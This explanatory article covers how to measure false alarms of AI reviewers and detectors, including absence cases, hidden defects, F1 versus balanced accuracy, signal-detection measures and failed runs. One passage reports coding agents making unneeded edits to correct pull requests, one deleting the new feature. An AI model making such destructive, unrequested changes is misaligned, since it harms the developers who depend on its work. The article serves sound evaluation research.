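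A tester who finds a shortcut can check whether systems use it. The researchers took the four languages with the strongest link and compared each model's accuracy on sentences where the length rule gave the right answer with its accuracy on sentences where the rule gave the wrong one. A model that relied on length would do much better on the first group. Across nine models, the difference ranged from 10 percentage points worse on the first group to 6 points better, so length probably didn't help them much. The models judged each sentence in a separate request, so they had no chance to learn the pattern, though a model trained on similar items could have learned it.

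Testers can look for less obvious clues by training a simple classifier on surface features, such as word counts, punctuation and the number of comments. If it can separate items with problems from items without them in data it hasn't seen, the set has a shortcut. Another test is to hide the part of the item that contains the evidence. If a system can tell real network faults from false complaints by reading only the tickets, it must be using the wording. For planted errors, testers can add harmless edits to the clean copies. If the false-alarm rate rises, the system is reacting to the edits.

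### The share of clean items and the wording of the task

Test sets differ in how many of their items are clean. In M-GATE's grammar test, 50% of the items are clean, compared with 10% in Sphinx. In PrimeVul's full test set, which includes many functions outside the pairs, 97.3% of the functions are benign, so a program that called every function safe would be 97.3% accurate. StarCoder2, a coding model that Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul, was 97.0% accurate but judged only 2.3% of pairs correctly.

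If a system sees each item separately, changing the share of clean items doesn't change its expected false-alarm rate, but it does change how precisely the tester can measure that rate. For example, if a system flags 10 of 50 clean items, its measured rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. The share has a more direct effect when a system can learn from it. Ding and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 on three benign functions for each vulnerable one. The model then called both versions of a function safe in 91% of pairs, up from 78% with worked examples in the prompt, and judged 1.2% of pairs correctly.

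The wording of the task can also push a system towards reporting a problem. "List the bugs in this function" implies that there are some, whereas "List any bugs in this function, or reply 'None'" allows for there being none. M-GATE asks whether a sentence has any grammar or spelling issues and accepts only "Yes" or "No", so clearing a sentence takes no more effort than flagging it.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) used a more leading request, asking coding agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Each agent made 25 attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five. When the agents worked with an automatic checker, which found nothing to act on, they left the code alone in all 75 attempts. The word "fix" may have encouraged the edits,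 but the agents might also have made them after a neutral request. To find out, a tester would have to give the same agents the same code with both wordings.

The prompt wording must be the same for clean and defect items, or the system can use the difference to tell them apart. After telling the system that it may report no problems, the tester should also measure the detection rate again, in case it has fallen along with the false-alarm rate.

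## How one establishes that nothing is wrong

A tester can label an item as defective after confirming one defect. To label an absence case with the same confidence, the tester would have to rule out every possible defect, which nobody can do for most code, documents and proofs. Testers usually know only that no one has found a defect so far. When a system reports a problem in such an item, the report may be false, or it may identify a real defect that the testers missed.

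### How hidden defects distort the false-alarm rate

Suppose a share *u* of the supposedly clean items contain a real defect, and the system finds that defect with probability *r*. On the items that really are clean, the system reports a problem at its true false-alarm rate, *f*. A tester who counts every report as a false alarm will measure

measured rate = (1 − *u*)*f* + *ur*

If *f* is 5%, *u* is 10% and *r* is 80%, the clean items contribute 4.5 percentage points and the hidden defects contribute 8. The measured rate is 12.5%, two and a half times the true one, and almost two-thirds of the apparent false alarms are discoveries. (The formula leaves out false findings on items that also have a hidden defect. Here they would add about 0.1 points.)

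Hidden defects raise the measured false-alarm rate more for a system that is better at finding them. Suppose a strong system has a true false-alarm rate of 3% and finds 80% of hidden defects, while a weak one has a rate of 8% and finds 20%. If 10% of the items have a hidden defect, the measured rate is 10.7% for the strong system and 9.2% for the weak one, so the strong system looks worse. The measured rate would be 10% for a perfect system and zero for a program that never reports anything.

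The problem is worse in sets of hard absence cases. If the tester in the first example kept only the items that the system had flagged, 64% of them would contain a real defect. M-GATE's linguists chose sentences that models had misjudged, so the later check by two other linguists was essential.

A tester who knows *u* and *r* can solve the formula for *f*. To estimate *u*, experts can recheck a random sample, but they will miss some defects too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which looks for wrong labels in image collections, corrects for such misses by testing the annotator on images whose true labels are known. The annotator never called a correct label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The observed share of wrong labels is therefore 71% of the true share, so an observed share of 10% would mean a true share of about 14%.

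### Flawed proofs with full marks

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had AI models check proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof counted as correct only if human graders had given it all seven points. Their method rejects a proof as soon as any of several checks finds an error. Its most efficient version checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter.

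On the full set of 1,000 solutions, this method raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%. The measured false-alarm rate also rose, from 8.3% to 15.0%. To check whether these were really false alarms, Huang and colleagues reread some of the supposedly correct proofs that each model had rejected. They called an objection critical if it exposed an error that undermined the proof or a gap that would be hard to fill, minor if it concerned a typo or an easily repaired slip, and nonsense if it came from a misunderstanding by the model.

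| Model | Rejections reviewed | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Of the three stronger models' 50 objections, 42 identified a real flaw and 27 a critical one. The paper's claim that most identified critical flaws holds for the three models together, but not for GPT-5 alone. Nearly all of Qwen's objections were nonsense. Correcting the labels would therefore lower the stronger models' false-alarm rates considerably and leave Qwen's almost unchanged.

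How far the rates would fall depends on whether rejections over minor objections count as false alarms. The models were prompted to accept a proof that had only minor, easily fixable issues, so by that rule these rejections were mistakes. If the 20 cases reviewed for GPT-5-mini are typical, its true false-alarm rate is about 8% with these rejections counted and about 3% without them, compared with the measured 15%.

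Some items are hard to classify under any rule. In one solution that received full marks, the model that wrote it works through a case, reaches a contradiction, writes that it has made a mistake and starts the case again. Graders can reasonably disagree about how much the abandoned attempt matters. In a study of clinical notes, the share with something reportable varied from 27.8% to 96.5% depending on the standard applied. Testers therefore need to decide what counts as a defect before they label anything, and to give the system the same standard.

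The review is limited as evidence because the researchers were checking objections that their own method had produced, which may have made them more willing to accept doubtful ones. They also reread only rejected proofs, so they could not count the flawed proofs that both the graders and the models had accepted. A tester who corrects labels this way should also rescore every system, because under the old labels a model that accepted one of the critically flawed proofs got credit for correctly clearing it when it had missed an error.

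Graders make such mistakes in other fields too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, cites a sample of tasks in which models turn questions into database queries. Annotators had made errors in 62% of the tasks.

### Construction and mechanical checks

The simulated drug trial gives the firmest guarantee that there is nothing to find, because the tester generated the data with no drug effect. Nobody can generate a realistic program or medical note that is certain to contain no mistakes.

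Mathematics comes close to such a guarantee with formal languages such as Lean, in which a program checks every step of a proof. But Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that formal libraries are far from covering modern research, and that experts can need months or years to formalize a result. A formal proof also doesn't show that the original text is sound, because the person or model that translated it may have filled a gap. In that case the theorem is true, but a reviewer who reports the gap in the original text is right.

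Other mechanical checks take less work but cover less. A test suite shows that a program gives the right outputs on the inputs it tries, and a network probe shows that the tested connections work. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) compares app-store records with antivirus results. It describes an antivirus warning as strong support for the label "removed" but a clean scan as only weak support for "stable", because an app can break the store's rules without containing malware, for example by sending spam.

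The checker can also have bugs. According to *Checking the Checkers*, when rule-based graders of mathematical answers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers, often because of formatting or notation. That loses good candidates for absence cases but does not put a defect among them. Accepting wrong answers does more harm here. One grader accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, so a tester who relied on it could have labelled wrong solutions as clean.

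### Filters and panels

Where no mechanical check is available, the tester can ask people or models to look for defects before the test begins. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *MMPCBench*, which tests whether models notice flawed questions about images. They planted flaws, such as a contradiction between the text and the picture, and did not tell the models to look for any. The main benchmark has 3,146 flawed inputs and no valid ones. To measure false alarms, the researchers returned to the original questions, but some that the source collections labelled correct were ambiguous or contradictory. They therefore kept a question only if two validators independently judged it valid, which left 639 pairs of a valid input and its flawed version.

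GPT-5-mini objected to six of the 639 valid inputs (0.94%), Gemini 3 Pro to eight (1.25%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to ten (1.56%). The three Qwen3-VL models objected to between 18.8% and 21.8%. They also caught more of the flawed inputs (between 52.6% and 58.8%) than GPT-5-mini (25.2%) or Claude (39.6%).

The low rates limit how many defects the validators could have missed. Gemini 3 Pro caught 38.3% of the planted flaws. If it caught hidden flaws equally often, at most about 3% of the valid inputs could contain one, since otherwise it would have objected to more of them. The true share could be higher, because flaws that two validators missed are probably harder to spot than planted ones. Even so, hidden flaws are unlikely to explain much of the Qwen models' rate of around 20%.

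Two validators can be much better than one. Suppose 10% of the candidate items have a hidden defect, and each validator catches 70% of these but also rejects 10% of the sound items. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of the defective items and 81% of the sound ones will pass both, so the share of items with a hidden defect will fall from 10% to 1.2%. The system in the earlier example, whose measured rate was 12.5%, would then have a measured rate of 5.9%, close to its true rate of 5%. But the gain is smaller when validators have similar training, because they tend to miss the same things.

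Filtering can also leave a set of items that are easier to clear. The validators in this example discard 19% of the sound items, probably the ones that look most suspicious, so a system's false-alarm rate on the rest may be lower than it would be in use. This is worse when the validators are models, because a similar model under test will tend to clear the remaining items for the same reasons the validators did.

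A panel can instead judge the findings after the test. This takes less work if systems report few problems, and it keeps the suspicious items in the set. The panel will still be unable to settle some findings, so it needs a verdict for them, like "ambiguous" in the peer-review benchmark, which has three verdicts. Suppose a system flags 12 of 100 supposedly clean items, and the panel calls four findings real, five false and three ambiguous. The tester can then report between five and eight false alarms. *Hard or Mislabeled?* does the same with unclear labels, counting them first as correct and then as wrong.

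### Reporting a bound instead of a rate

Barkallah and colleagues use both a bound and a panel in their tests of AI proof checkers. For one test, they collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed errors, 109 in total. A checker reads each paper and lists where it finds errors. Even after eight runs per paper, both the researchers' method and a simpler one missed roughly 40% of the known errors, and both reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones.

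Researchers may not know about every error in their paper, or may have corrected some without mentioning them. Barkallah and colleagues therefore treat the number of unmatched findings as an upper bound on the number of false ones, and the measured precision as a lower bound on the true precision. This is more honest than calling every unmatched finding false, but neither bound is guaranteed to hold. A finding counts as a match if it names the right lemma or theorem, even if it gives the wrong reason, so some matched findings may also be false.

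The researchers also tested the checkers on AI-written solutions to research problems. Two or three mathematicians had refereed each solution, and the researchers kept only those that all the referees said needed major revisions or all said were essentially flawless. This left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. The checkers now had to give the right reason for an error as well as its location. In a single run, the researchers' method found 66% of the errors the referees had found, with a precision of 77%. The simpler method found 54%, with a precision of 76%.

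Barkallah and colleagues say false positives can be counted in this set because the referees' list is complete. Agreement among referees is good evidence, but the Olympiad graders' mistakes call for caution, and "essentially flawless" allows for small errors. The set is also too small to measure a false-alarm rate on whole proofs. A checker that wrongly rejects half of all correct proofs would still accept all three one time in eight.

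### When a remark about repaired code is false

The tester can also make a narrower claim, such as that a patch has removed the known vulnerability. It is then hard to decide how to treat a system's report of a different problem.

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 114 vulnerabilities, using the code before and after each patch. Each model had to say whether the code was vulnerable and explain why, and GPT-5 compared the explanation with the recorded cause. The researchers score the two versions differently. On vulnerable code, a correct verdict with the wrong cause counts as a miss. On patched code, a verdict of "vulnerable" can still count as a correct clearance if the explanation leaves out the repaired vulnerability or recognizes the fix. Lu and colleagues argue that such an answer may show a good understanding of the code and is not a false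 alarm about the original vulnerability.

The lenient rule avoids penalizing a system for finding a second, real bug in the patched function, but it doesn't require anyone to check that the second bug exists. In the patched `append` function, GPT-4o warned about a null pointer that the project's own `erealloc` function makes impossible. The warning doesn't mention the repaired overflow, so the lenient rule could count it as a correct clearance, although a developer would still have received a false report. Under this rule, a system that invented an unrelated bug in both versions of every function would get the same score as one that reported nothing.

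The rule probably had a modest effect in this study. The researchers read 400 of the 4,560 explanations themselves, half of which GPT-5 had judged to match and half not, and found 14 cases of the kind the rule excuses. If the sample is typical, the rule changed about 120 of the 2,280 answers on patched code, or 5%, from false alarms to clearances. But the rule's boundary is not sharp. GPT-5's general instructions treated a different cause as a mismatch, so two similar complaints about patched code could be judged differently.

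The opposite rule, that every remark on a patched function is false, would have given the right result for `append`. But if the project had used the standard `realloc`, the same warning would have been correct, and the rule would still have counted it as false. A tester can avoid both mistakes by counting a report of the repaired vulnerability as false and checking whether any other remark is correct. If there are too many other remarks to check, the tester can report them separately and estimate from a sample how many are correct.

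Evaluators can also narrow the question. In a second version of the test, Lu and colleagues named a type of vulnerability and asked only whether the code had one of that type. For the patched `append`, the question would be whether it has an integer overflow, and the answer is no whatever else may be wrong with it. With this prompt, the share of correct verdicts that rested on a wrong explanation fell from 34.6% to 26.1%. But the prompt names the type of vulnerability to look for, which a reviewer of new code would not know. A low false-alarm rate on such a test is weak evidence of how many other problems the system would invent if asked to find anything wrong.

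## How false findings are scored

People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the false-discovery share, which is the share of a system's findings that are false (1 minus precision). The false-discovery share falls when the tester adds defect items, even if the system treats clean items the same as before.

Suppose systems A and B make one finding on each item they flag. On 100 defect items and 100 absence cases, A makes 155 findings, of which 60 are false (39%), and B makes 80, of which 10 are false (12.5%). If the tester adds 900 similar defect items, A's false-discovery share drops to 6% and B's to 1.4%. Their false-alarm rates stay at 60% and 10%, because those measure only the share of absence cases each system flags.

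Vendors don't always distinguish the false-positive rate from the share of flags that are false. In *What Level of False Positives Is Acceptable in AI Code Review*, written for the vendor CodeAnt AI, Sood defines the false-positive rate as 1 minus precision. Later on the same page, Sood gives the standard formula, which divides false alarms by all clean items, and offers the share of flags as an alternative. For the cost estimate, Sood multiplies a 15% rate by 50 pull requests to get 7.5 false flags a week, which treats the rate as false flags per pull request. Elsewhere on the page, a pull request receives five comments. If 15% of those were false, there would be 37.5 false flags a week.

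### When only findings can be counted

Sometimes a tester can measure the false-discovery share but not the false-alarm rate. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, had AI agents play a role-playing game and report bugs. They prepared 48 quests (some with related quests bundled in), each in a clean version and a version with a planted bug. A judge model with access to the game's code then classified each report as the planted bug, a real bug that nobody had planted, a false report or inconclusive. They calculate

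precision = (planted bugs reported + other real bugs reported) / all reports

false-discovery share = false reports / all reports

Inconclusive reports stay in the denominator, so the two figures may not add up to 100%. If an agent makes no reports, both are undefined, and Maniar and Banatt write "N/A" instead of zero.

| Model | Reports | Planted bugs found | False reports | False-discovery share |
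|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 21 of 48 | 3 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74 | 26 of 48 | 2 | 2.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 31 of 48 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56 | 31 of 48 | 6 | 10.7% |

Maniar and Banatt explain that a false-positive rate would need "a defined population of negative decisions". An agent walks past many doors, characters and lines of dialogue without reporting them, and nobody counts each one as a decision. A clean quest, meaning one with no planted bugs, doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it may still have other bugs. Astra found 11 distinct bugs that nobody had planted.

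The tester could still calculate a rate per quest by counting the clean versions that received at least one report judged false. Argon made six false reports in total, so at most six of the 48 clean versions (12.5%) received one.

These figures depend on the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which was one of the four models under test. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows one way to check a judge. Kwon took 12 real findings about code and made each one false with a small change, such as moving the problem to the wrong place. The judge rejected all 12. It accepted 11 of 12 unaltered findings and gave no verdict on the other. Twelve cases are too few to show that the judge is reliable, but a judge that accepts everything would have failed this test.

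Kwon also warns that a review tool can raise its precision by deleting findings, if it tends to delete wrong ones. Precision doesn't show how many real findings the tool also deleted, so testers should report the detection rate alongside it.

### Many checks on one item

The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose a reviewer runs 20 independent checks on each file, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm. The chance that a clean file passes all of them is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so 33% of clean files receive at least one false finding.

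Both figures are correct. The 2% is the rate for each check, which a developer needs when deciding which check to remove, and the 33% is the rate for the whole file, which a team needs if it blocks a change whenever any check fails. This difference is why Gupta and colleagues' narrow questions did better individually than the broad one but failed more unaltered notes when combined.

A third useful figure is the average number of false findings per clean item, which is 0.4 in the 20-check example. It tracks a reviewer's workload more closely, since dismissing ten false findings takes longer than dismissing one. It can also show improvements that the false-alarm rate doesn't show. If a system goes from ten false findings on every clean file to one, the average falls from ten to one, but the false-alarm rate stays at 100%.

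### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

To rank systems, testers often combine the detection rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f* into one number. Youden's J is the difference between them:

J = *h* − *f*

The OWASP Benchmark uses this score, which is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for guessing. System A scores 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and system B scores 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean items that the system clears:

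balanced accuracy = (*h* + 1 − *f*) / 2 = (1 + J) / 2

It is 0.675 for A and 0.80 for B. It always ranks systems in the same order as J because it is J on a different scale.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give J a more concrete meaning. They consider AI judges that estimate how common some behaviour is, such as policy violations by a chatbot. If the true share is π, a judge will flag

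flagged share = π*h* + (1 − π)*f* = *f* + Jπ

J is therefore the fraction of a real difference in defect rates that appears in the flag rates. If one company's defect rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, B's flag rate will be 6 points higher for that company and A's only 3.5. A tester can also estimate the base rate by solving the formula for it. If B flags 11.8% of a company's files, the estimate is (0.118 − 0.10) / 0.60, or 3%.

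### Separating discrimination from the reporting threshold

J doesn't show whether a system tends to report too much or too little. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether language models call an external tool at the right times. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

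Signal-detection theory separates these two properties. In its standard model, every item gives the system some amount of evidence that a problem exists. The evidence varies from item to item, but defect items give more of it on average. The system reports a problem when the evidence exceeds its threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, written *c*, is measured from the midpoint between them:

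d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

*c* = −½ [z(*h*) + z(*f*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.95) is 1.64, because 95% of a normal distribution lies below a point 1.64 standard deviations above its mean. For system A, d′ is 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. A negative *c* means the system tends to report problems, and a positive *c* means it tends not to.

| Measure | System A | System B |
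|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.675 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| Threshold, *c* | −0.95 | 0.38 |

B therefore discriminates better, and A has a much lower threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same two measures for AI overseers that accept or reject another system's recommendation, and counts rejecting a flawed recommendation as a hit.

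Dong and colleagues point out that *c* depends on the mix of examples in each benchmark, so testers can't compare its value across benchmarks. A set of hard absence cases will make the same system look less cautious than a set of easy ones. z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so a system with no false alarms has no finite d′ unless the tester adjusts the counts slightly.

These formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally among defect items and clean ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a measure for cases where it doesn't:

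d_a = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*s* z(*h*) − z(*f*)]

where *s* is the standard deviation of the evidence on clean items divided by that on defect items. If *s* is 1, this equals d′. B stays ahead of A unless *s* is above about 1.37. A single pair of rates can't show what *s* is, so the tester needs results at several thresholds, for example from confidence ratings. With those, the tester can also plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate and use the area under the curve, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

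### Why F1 can favour always reporting

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, ignores correct clearances. In terms of the four outcomes,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A program that always reports a problem has a detection rate of 1, and its precision equals the base rate π. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

At a base rate of 50%, this is already 0.667. At 90%, it is 0.947, which beats both A and B:

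| System | F1 with 90% defect items | F1 with 50% defect items |
|---|---|---|
| Always report | 0.947 | 0.667 |
| A | 0.942 | 0.745 |
| B | 0.818 | 0.778 |

The systems behave the same way in both columns, but their ranking reverses. The program that always reports overtakes B once more than two-thirds of the items have defects, and it overtakes A above 87.5%. Ordinary accuracy has the same weakness. With 90% defect items, it is 0.900 for always reporting, 0.895 for A and 0.720 for B. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which tests how a model rates damage to buildings, similarly warns that if severe cases are common, a lower threshold can raise accuracy and several related scores while discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

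The choice of metric can affect how developers configure a tool. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) evaluates scanners that look for attempts to make a chatbot leak its instructions. It found that choosing a threshold to maximize F1 could give a score of 95.6% with a false-positive rate of 100%. By the F1 formula, a scanner that flagged every prompt would earn that score if about 92% of the test prompts were attacks. At the extreme, *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports results only on vulnerable functions, so accuracy equals the detection rate.

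A judge that reports fewer problems can score higher on F1. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 examples, of which 8.3% were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of 15%, and the second caught 57% with a rate of 8%. The second judge scored higher on F1 (0.47 to 0.45), while the first scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). When defects are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces many false findings relative to the number of real ones, which lowers F1 heavily.

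### F1 in a test of clinical notes

In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) found that F1 rewarded over-reporting in practice. They asked 15 open models whether individual clinical notes contained a medical error. One of their four test sets, MS-Test, has 311 notes with an error and 286 without. They used a neutral prompt and a conservative one, which told the model to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous, and ran each with and without randomness in the model's output.

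With the conservative prompt and randomness on, Gemma 3-4B had the highest F1 of the 15 models. Llama 3.1-70B had the highest balanced accuracy.

| System | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 0.685 | 0.500 | 100% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.676 | 0.523 | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.462 | 0.588 | 26.3% |

Gemma flagged 92.3% of the notes with errors, but also 87.8% of the clean ones. A program that flagged every note would have had a higher F1 than any of the 15 models in this comparison. Llama flagged 34.7% of the notes with errors and 17.1% of the clean ones. It distinguished between the two better than Gemma did, though still poorly, and it missed about two-thirds of the errors.

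Changing Llama's prompt shows how much F1 depends on the threshold. The neutral prompt raised the share of notes Llama flagged from 26.3% to 83.7%. Its F1 rose from 0.462 to 0.675, while its balanced accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.543. A developer choosing the prompt by F1 would have picked the neutral one, even though it made Llama slightly worse at telling the two kinds of note apart.

Ranking by F1 also places GPT-5 mini below Gemma on MS-Test, with an F1 of 0.66, even though its balanced accuracy of 0.69 was well above that of any open model. In 178 of the 240 runs across all the open models, test sets and settings, F1 was above 0.5 while balanced accuracy was at most 0.6.

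The share of notes flagged also varied by language, with Qwen 3-8B flagging 36% in the Chinese set and 69% in the Japanese set. More of the Japanese notes contained errors (64%, compared with 50%), but the model was too poor at telling notes with errors from notes without them for this to explain the whole gap. A false-alarm rate measured in one language may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in another.

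### Taking costs into account

Treating false alarms and misses as equally serious may be wrong too. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for security scanners, argues that missing a vulnerability is far more harmful than raising a false alarm. It therefore uses F3, which gives the detection rate nine times as much weight as precision *P*:

F3 = 10*Ph* / (9*P* + *h*)

It is reasonable to weight missed defects more heavily than false findings, but F3 worsens the problem that always reporting a defect scores well. Even when half the items contain defects, always reporting one scores 0.909, while A scores 0.900 and B scores 0.714.

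It is clearer to state the costs directly. If a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per item, in units of one false alarm, is

cost = *k*π(1 − *h*) + (1 − π)*f*

On the evenly split set, A is better than B if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. If only 3% of items have defects, a miss has to be more than about 65 times as bad. That may well be true of some vulnerabilities, but it almost certainly isn't true of a misleading variable name. At the same 3% base rate, flagging every item would be better than using A only if a miss were more than about 259 times as bad as a false alarm.

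The choice of metric also depends on the goal. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices between judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of them, compared with 61.7% for F1. This supports using balanced accuracy to estimate how common a behaviour is, but it doesn't show that a developer who has to read every flag should use it too.

### Scoring twins as pairs

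If each absence case is a repaired twin of a defect item, a tester can also score the two together. The system sees each version separately, and there are four possible outcomes for the pair. Suppose the 100 absence cases in the running example are twins of the 100 defect items. The results could be as follows:

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct: flags the defective version and clears the repaired one | 37 | 63 |
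| Both flagged | 58 | 7 |
| Both cleared | 3 | 27 |
| Both wrong: clears the defective version and flags the repaired one | 2 | 3 |

The both-correct share can't exceed the detection rate or the share of clean items the system clears. A program that always reports a problem therefore scores zero, regardless of its F1. Zhang and Beheshti found that the three models with the highest average F1 on MS-Test had the three lowest both-correct shares, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

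They also note that 13 of the 15 models averaged below 25%, the share a coin flip would get on a balanced set. A model can score below 25% without discriminating worse than a coin, because the score also depends on the model's threshold. A program that flags everything and one that flips a coin are equally unable to tell good notes from bad, but the first gets 0% of pairs right and the second 25%. Subtracting the both-wrong share from the both-correct share removes this difference and gives J, which is 35 points for A and 60 for B.

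Pairs also show whether a system responds to the change. If a model's verdicts on the two versions were independent, its both-correct share would equal *h*(1 − *f*). The actual share was lower in every combination of model and test set, averaging about 73% of that figure, probably because the two versions of a note differ by only one sentence and the model tends to give both the same verdict.

Requiring a model to point to the right sentence wouldn't necessarily reveal that it also flags correct notes. When models flagged both the correct and the faulty version of an MS-Test note, the evidence they quoted from the faulty version overlapped the actual error in 69% of cases, compared with about 13% for a sentence chosen at random. In 38% of these pairs, they quoted the relevant sentence in both versions and called both wrong, so they had found the right sentence but couldn't tell whether it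 was correct.

Pair scores can also hide the number of false findings. The agent that Pinzger and colleagues built beat earlier methods on pairs, but with Claude Opus 5.5 its precision on individual code statements was only 0.315, meaning the researchers had not recorded more than two-thirds of the statements it reported as vulnerable.

### Comparing systems at the same false-alarm rate

System A has a higher detection rate than system B but also a higher false-alarm rate, so the tester may want to compare their detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. If the systems give each finding a confidence score, the tester can raise each system's cut-off until its false-alarm rate falls to a chosen level, such as 10%, and then measure its detection rate.

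Without scores, the signal-detection model gives a rough prediction. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, A would detect about 54% of the defects and B about 70%. At a rate of 60%, A would detect about 95% and B about 98%. These predictions assume equal variance, and a real system may not be adjustable in this way. Language models that return only a list of problems often have no score to adjust, although a tester could run the model several times and use the share of runs that report a problem as the score.

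Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on separate labelled data. If the tester chooses the threshold and measures the false-alarm rate on the same clean items, the measured rate will probably be too low, because the threshold fits the chance features of those items.

### Runs without an answer

If a system crashes before it finishes reading the code, it reports no problems. This counts as a miss on a defect item, but on an absence case it can look like a correct clearance. A scorer that treats every empty output as "nothing found" will therefore give a system that often crashes a good false-alarm rate.

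Kwon encountered this problem in a test of AI code-review tools. One tool returned nothing in seven of its 24 runs. It found the planted defect in nine runs, which is 38% of all 24 but 53% of the 17 that produced output. Kwon's first scoring method, done by hand, had counted findings in four empty answers. The review software handled failures better, because its log recorded the empty list as "UNREVIEWED, not clean" when every reviewer in a run failed.

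Maniar and Banatt exclude failed launches and runs with missing records instead of counting them as bug-free, but they keep the reports from a run that reaches its time limit. Zhang and Beheshti exclude a pair of notes if they can't read the verdict on either one. To check this choice, they filled in the missing verdicts at random, and no model's average share of pairs with both verdicts correct changed by more than half a percentage point.

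How the tester counts failed runs can matter much more when they are common. Suppose a system gets 100 absence cases, reports a problem on nine, clears 81 and crashes on ten. Its false-alarm rate is 9% if crashes count as clearances and 10% if the tester excludes them. If all ten would have been false alarms, the rate would be 19%. The tester should report the number of crashes and count a case as cleared only if the system clearly states that it found no problems.

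### Small sets and repeated runs

A perfect result on a few absence cases is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If a system's true false-alarm rate is *f*, its chance of raising no false alarms on *n* independent clean items is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A system with a rate of 18% still has about a 5% chance of raising none on 15 items, so a tester who sees that result can't rule out a true rate of about 18% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 clean items with no false alarms, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

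Running the same items again doesn't solve this. Kwon tested four review set-ups on eight files with planted defects, running each set-up three times on each file. One set-up with two review passes found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, and a set-up with one pass found it in 14. A standard test that treats the 24 runs as independent gives a *p*-value of 0.017, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 1.7% of the time if the set-ups were equally good.

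But the runs weren't independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and set-up, the tool found the defect either every time or never. Kwon therefore compared the set-ups file by file. Swapping the two set-ups' results in every possible combination of the eight files gives 256 arrangements, and 16 of them have a difference at least as large as the observed one. The *p*-value rose to 0.0625, so the result was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Kwon estimates that a follow-up would need about 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and that more runs of the same eight wouldn't be enough.

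The same reasoning applies to clean items. If a system makes the same false finding on a function every time, three runs on 15 functions produce 45 verdicts but little more evidence than one run. The problem also affects individual findings. Kwon's judge rejected none of the 178 findings from one set-up, but Kwon does not treat the usual bound of about 2% as an upper limit on the error rate, partly because many of the findings came from the same file.

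Repeated runs still help measure consistency. Two of Kwon's set-ups used identical prompts for the first review pass, yet that pass found the defect in 15 of 24 runs in one and 20 of 24 in the other. A system that flags each clean item in one run out of three has the same average false-alarm rate as one that always flags the same third of them. A majority vote over several runs would remove most of the first system's false alarms but none of the second's.

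### From the test set to real use

To estimate how many flagged items will be real problems in use, the tester needs the base rate there:

precision = π*h* / [π*h* + (1 − π)*f*]

Suppose 3% of a company's files have a defect, close to the share of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's full test set. For every 1,000 files, 30 have a defect and 970 don't. If the systems perform as they did on the test set, the results will be:

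| | Real defects flagged | Clean files flagged | Share of flagged files with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 28.5 | 582 | 5% |
| System B | 21 | 97 | 18% |

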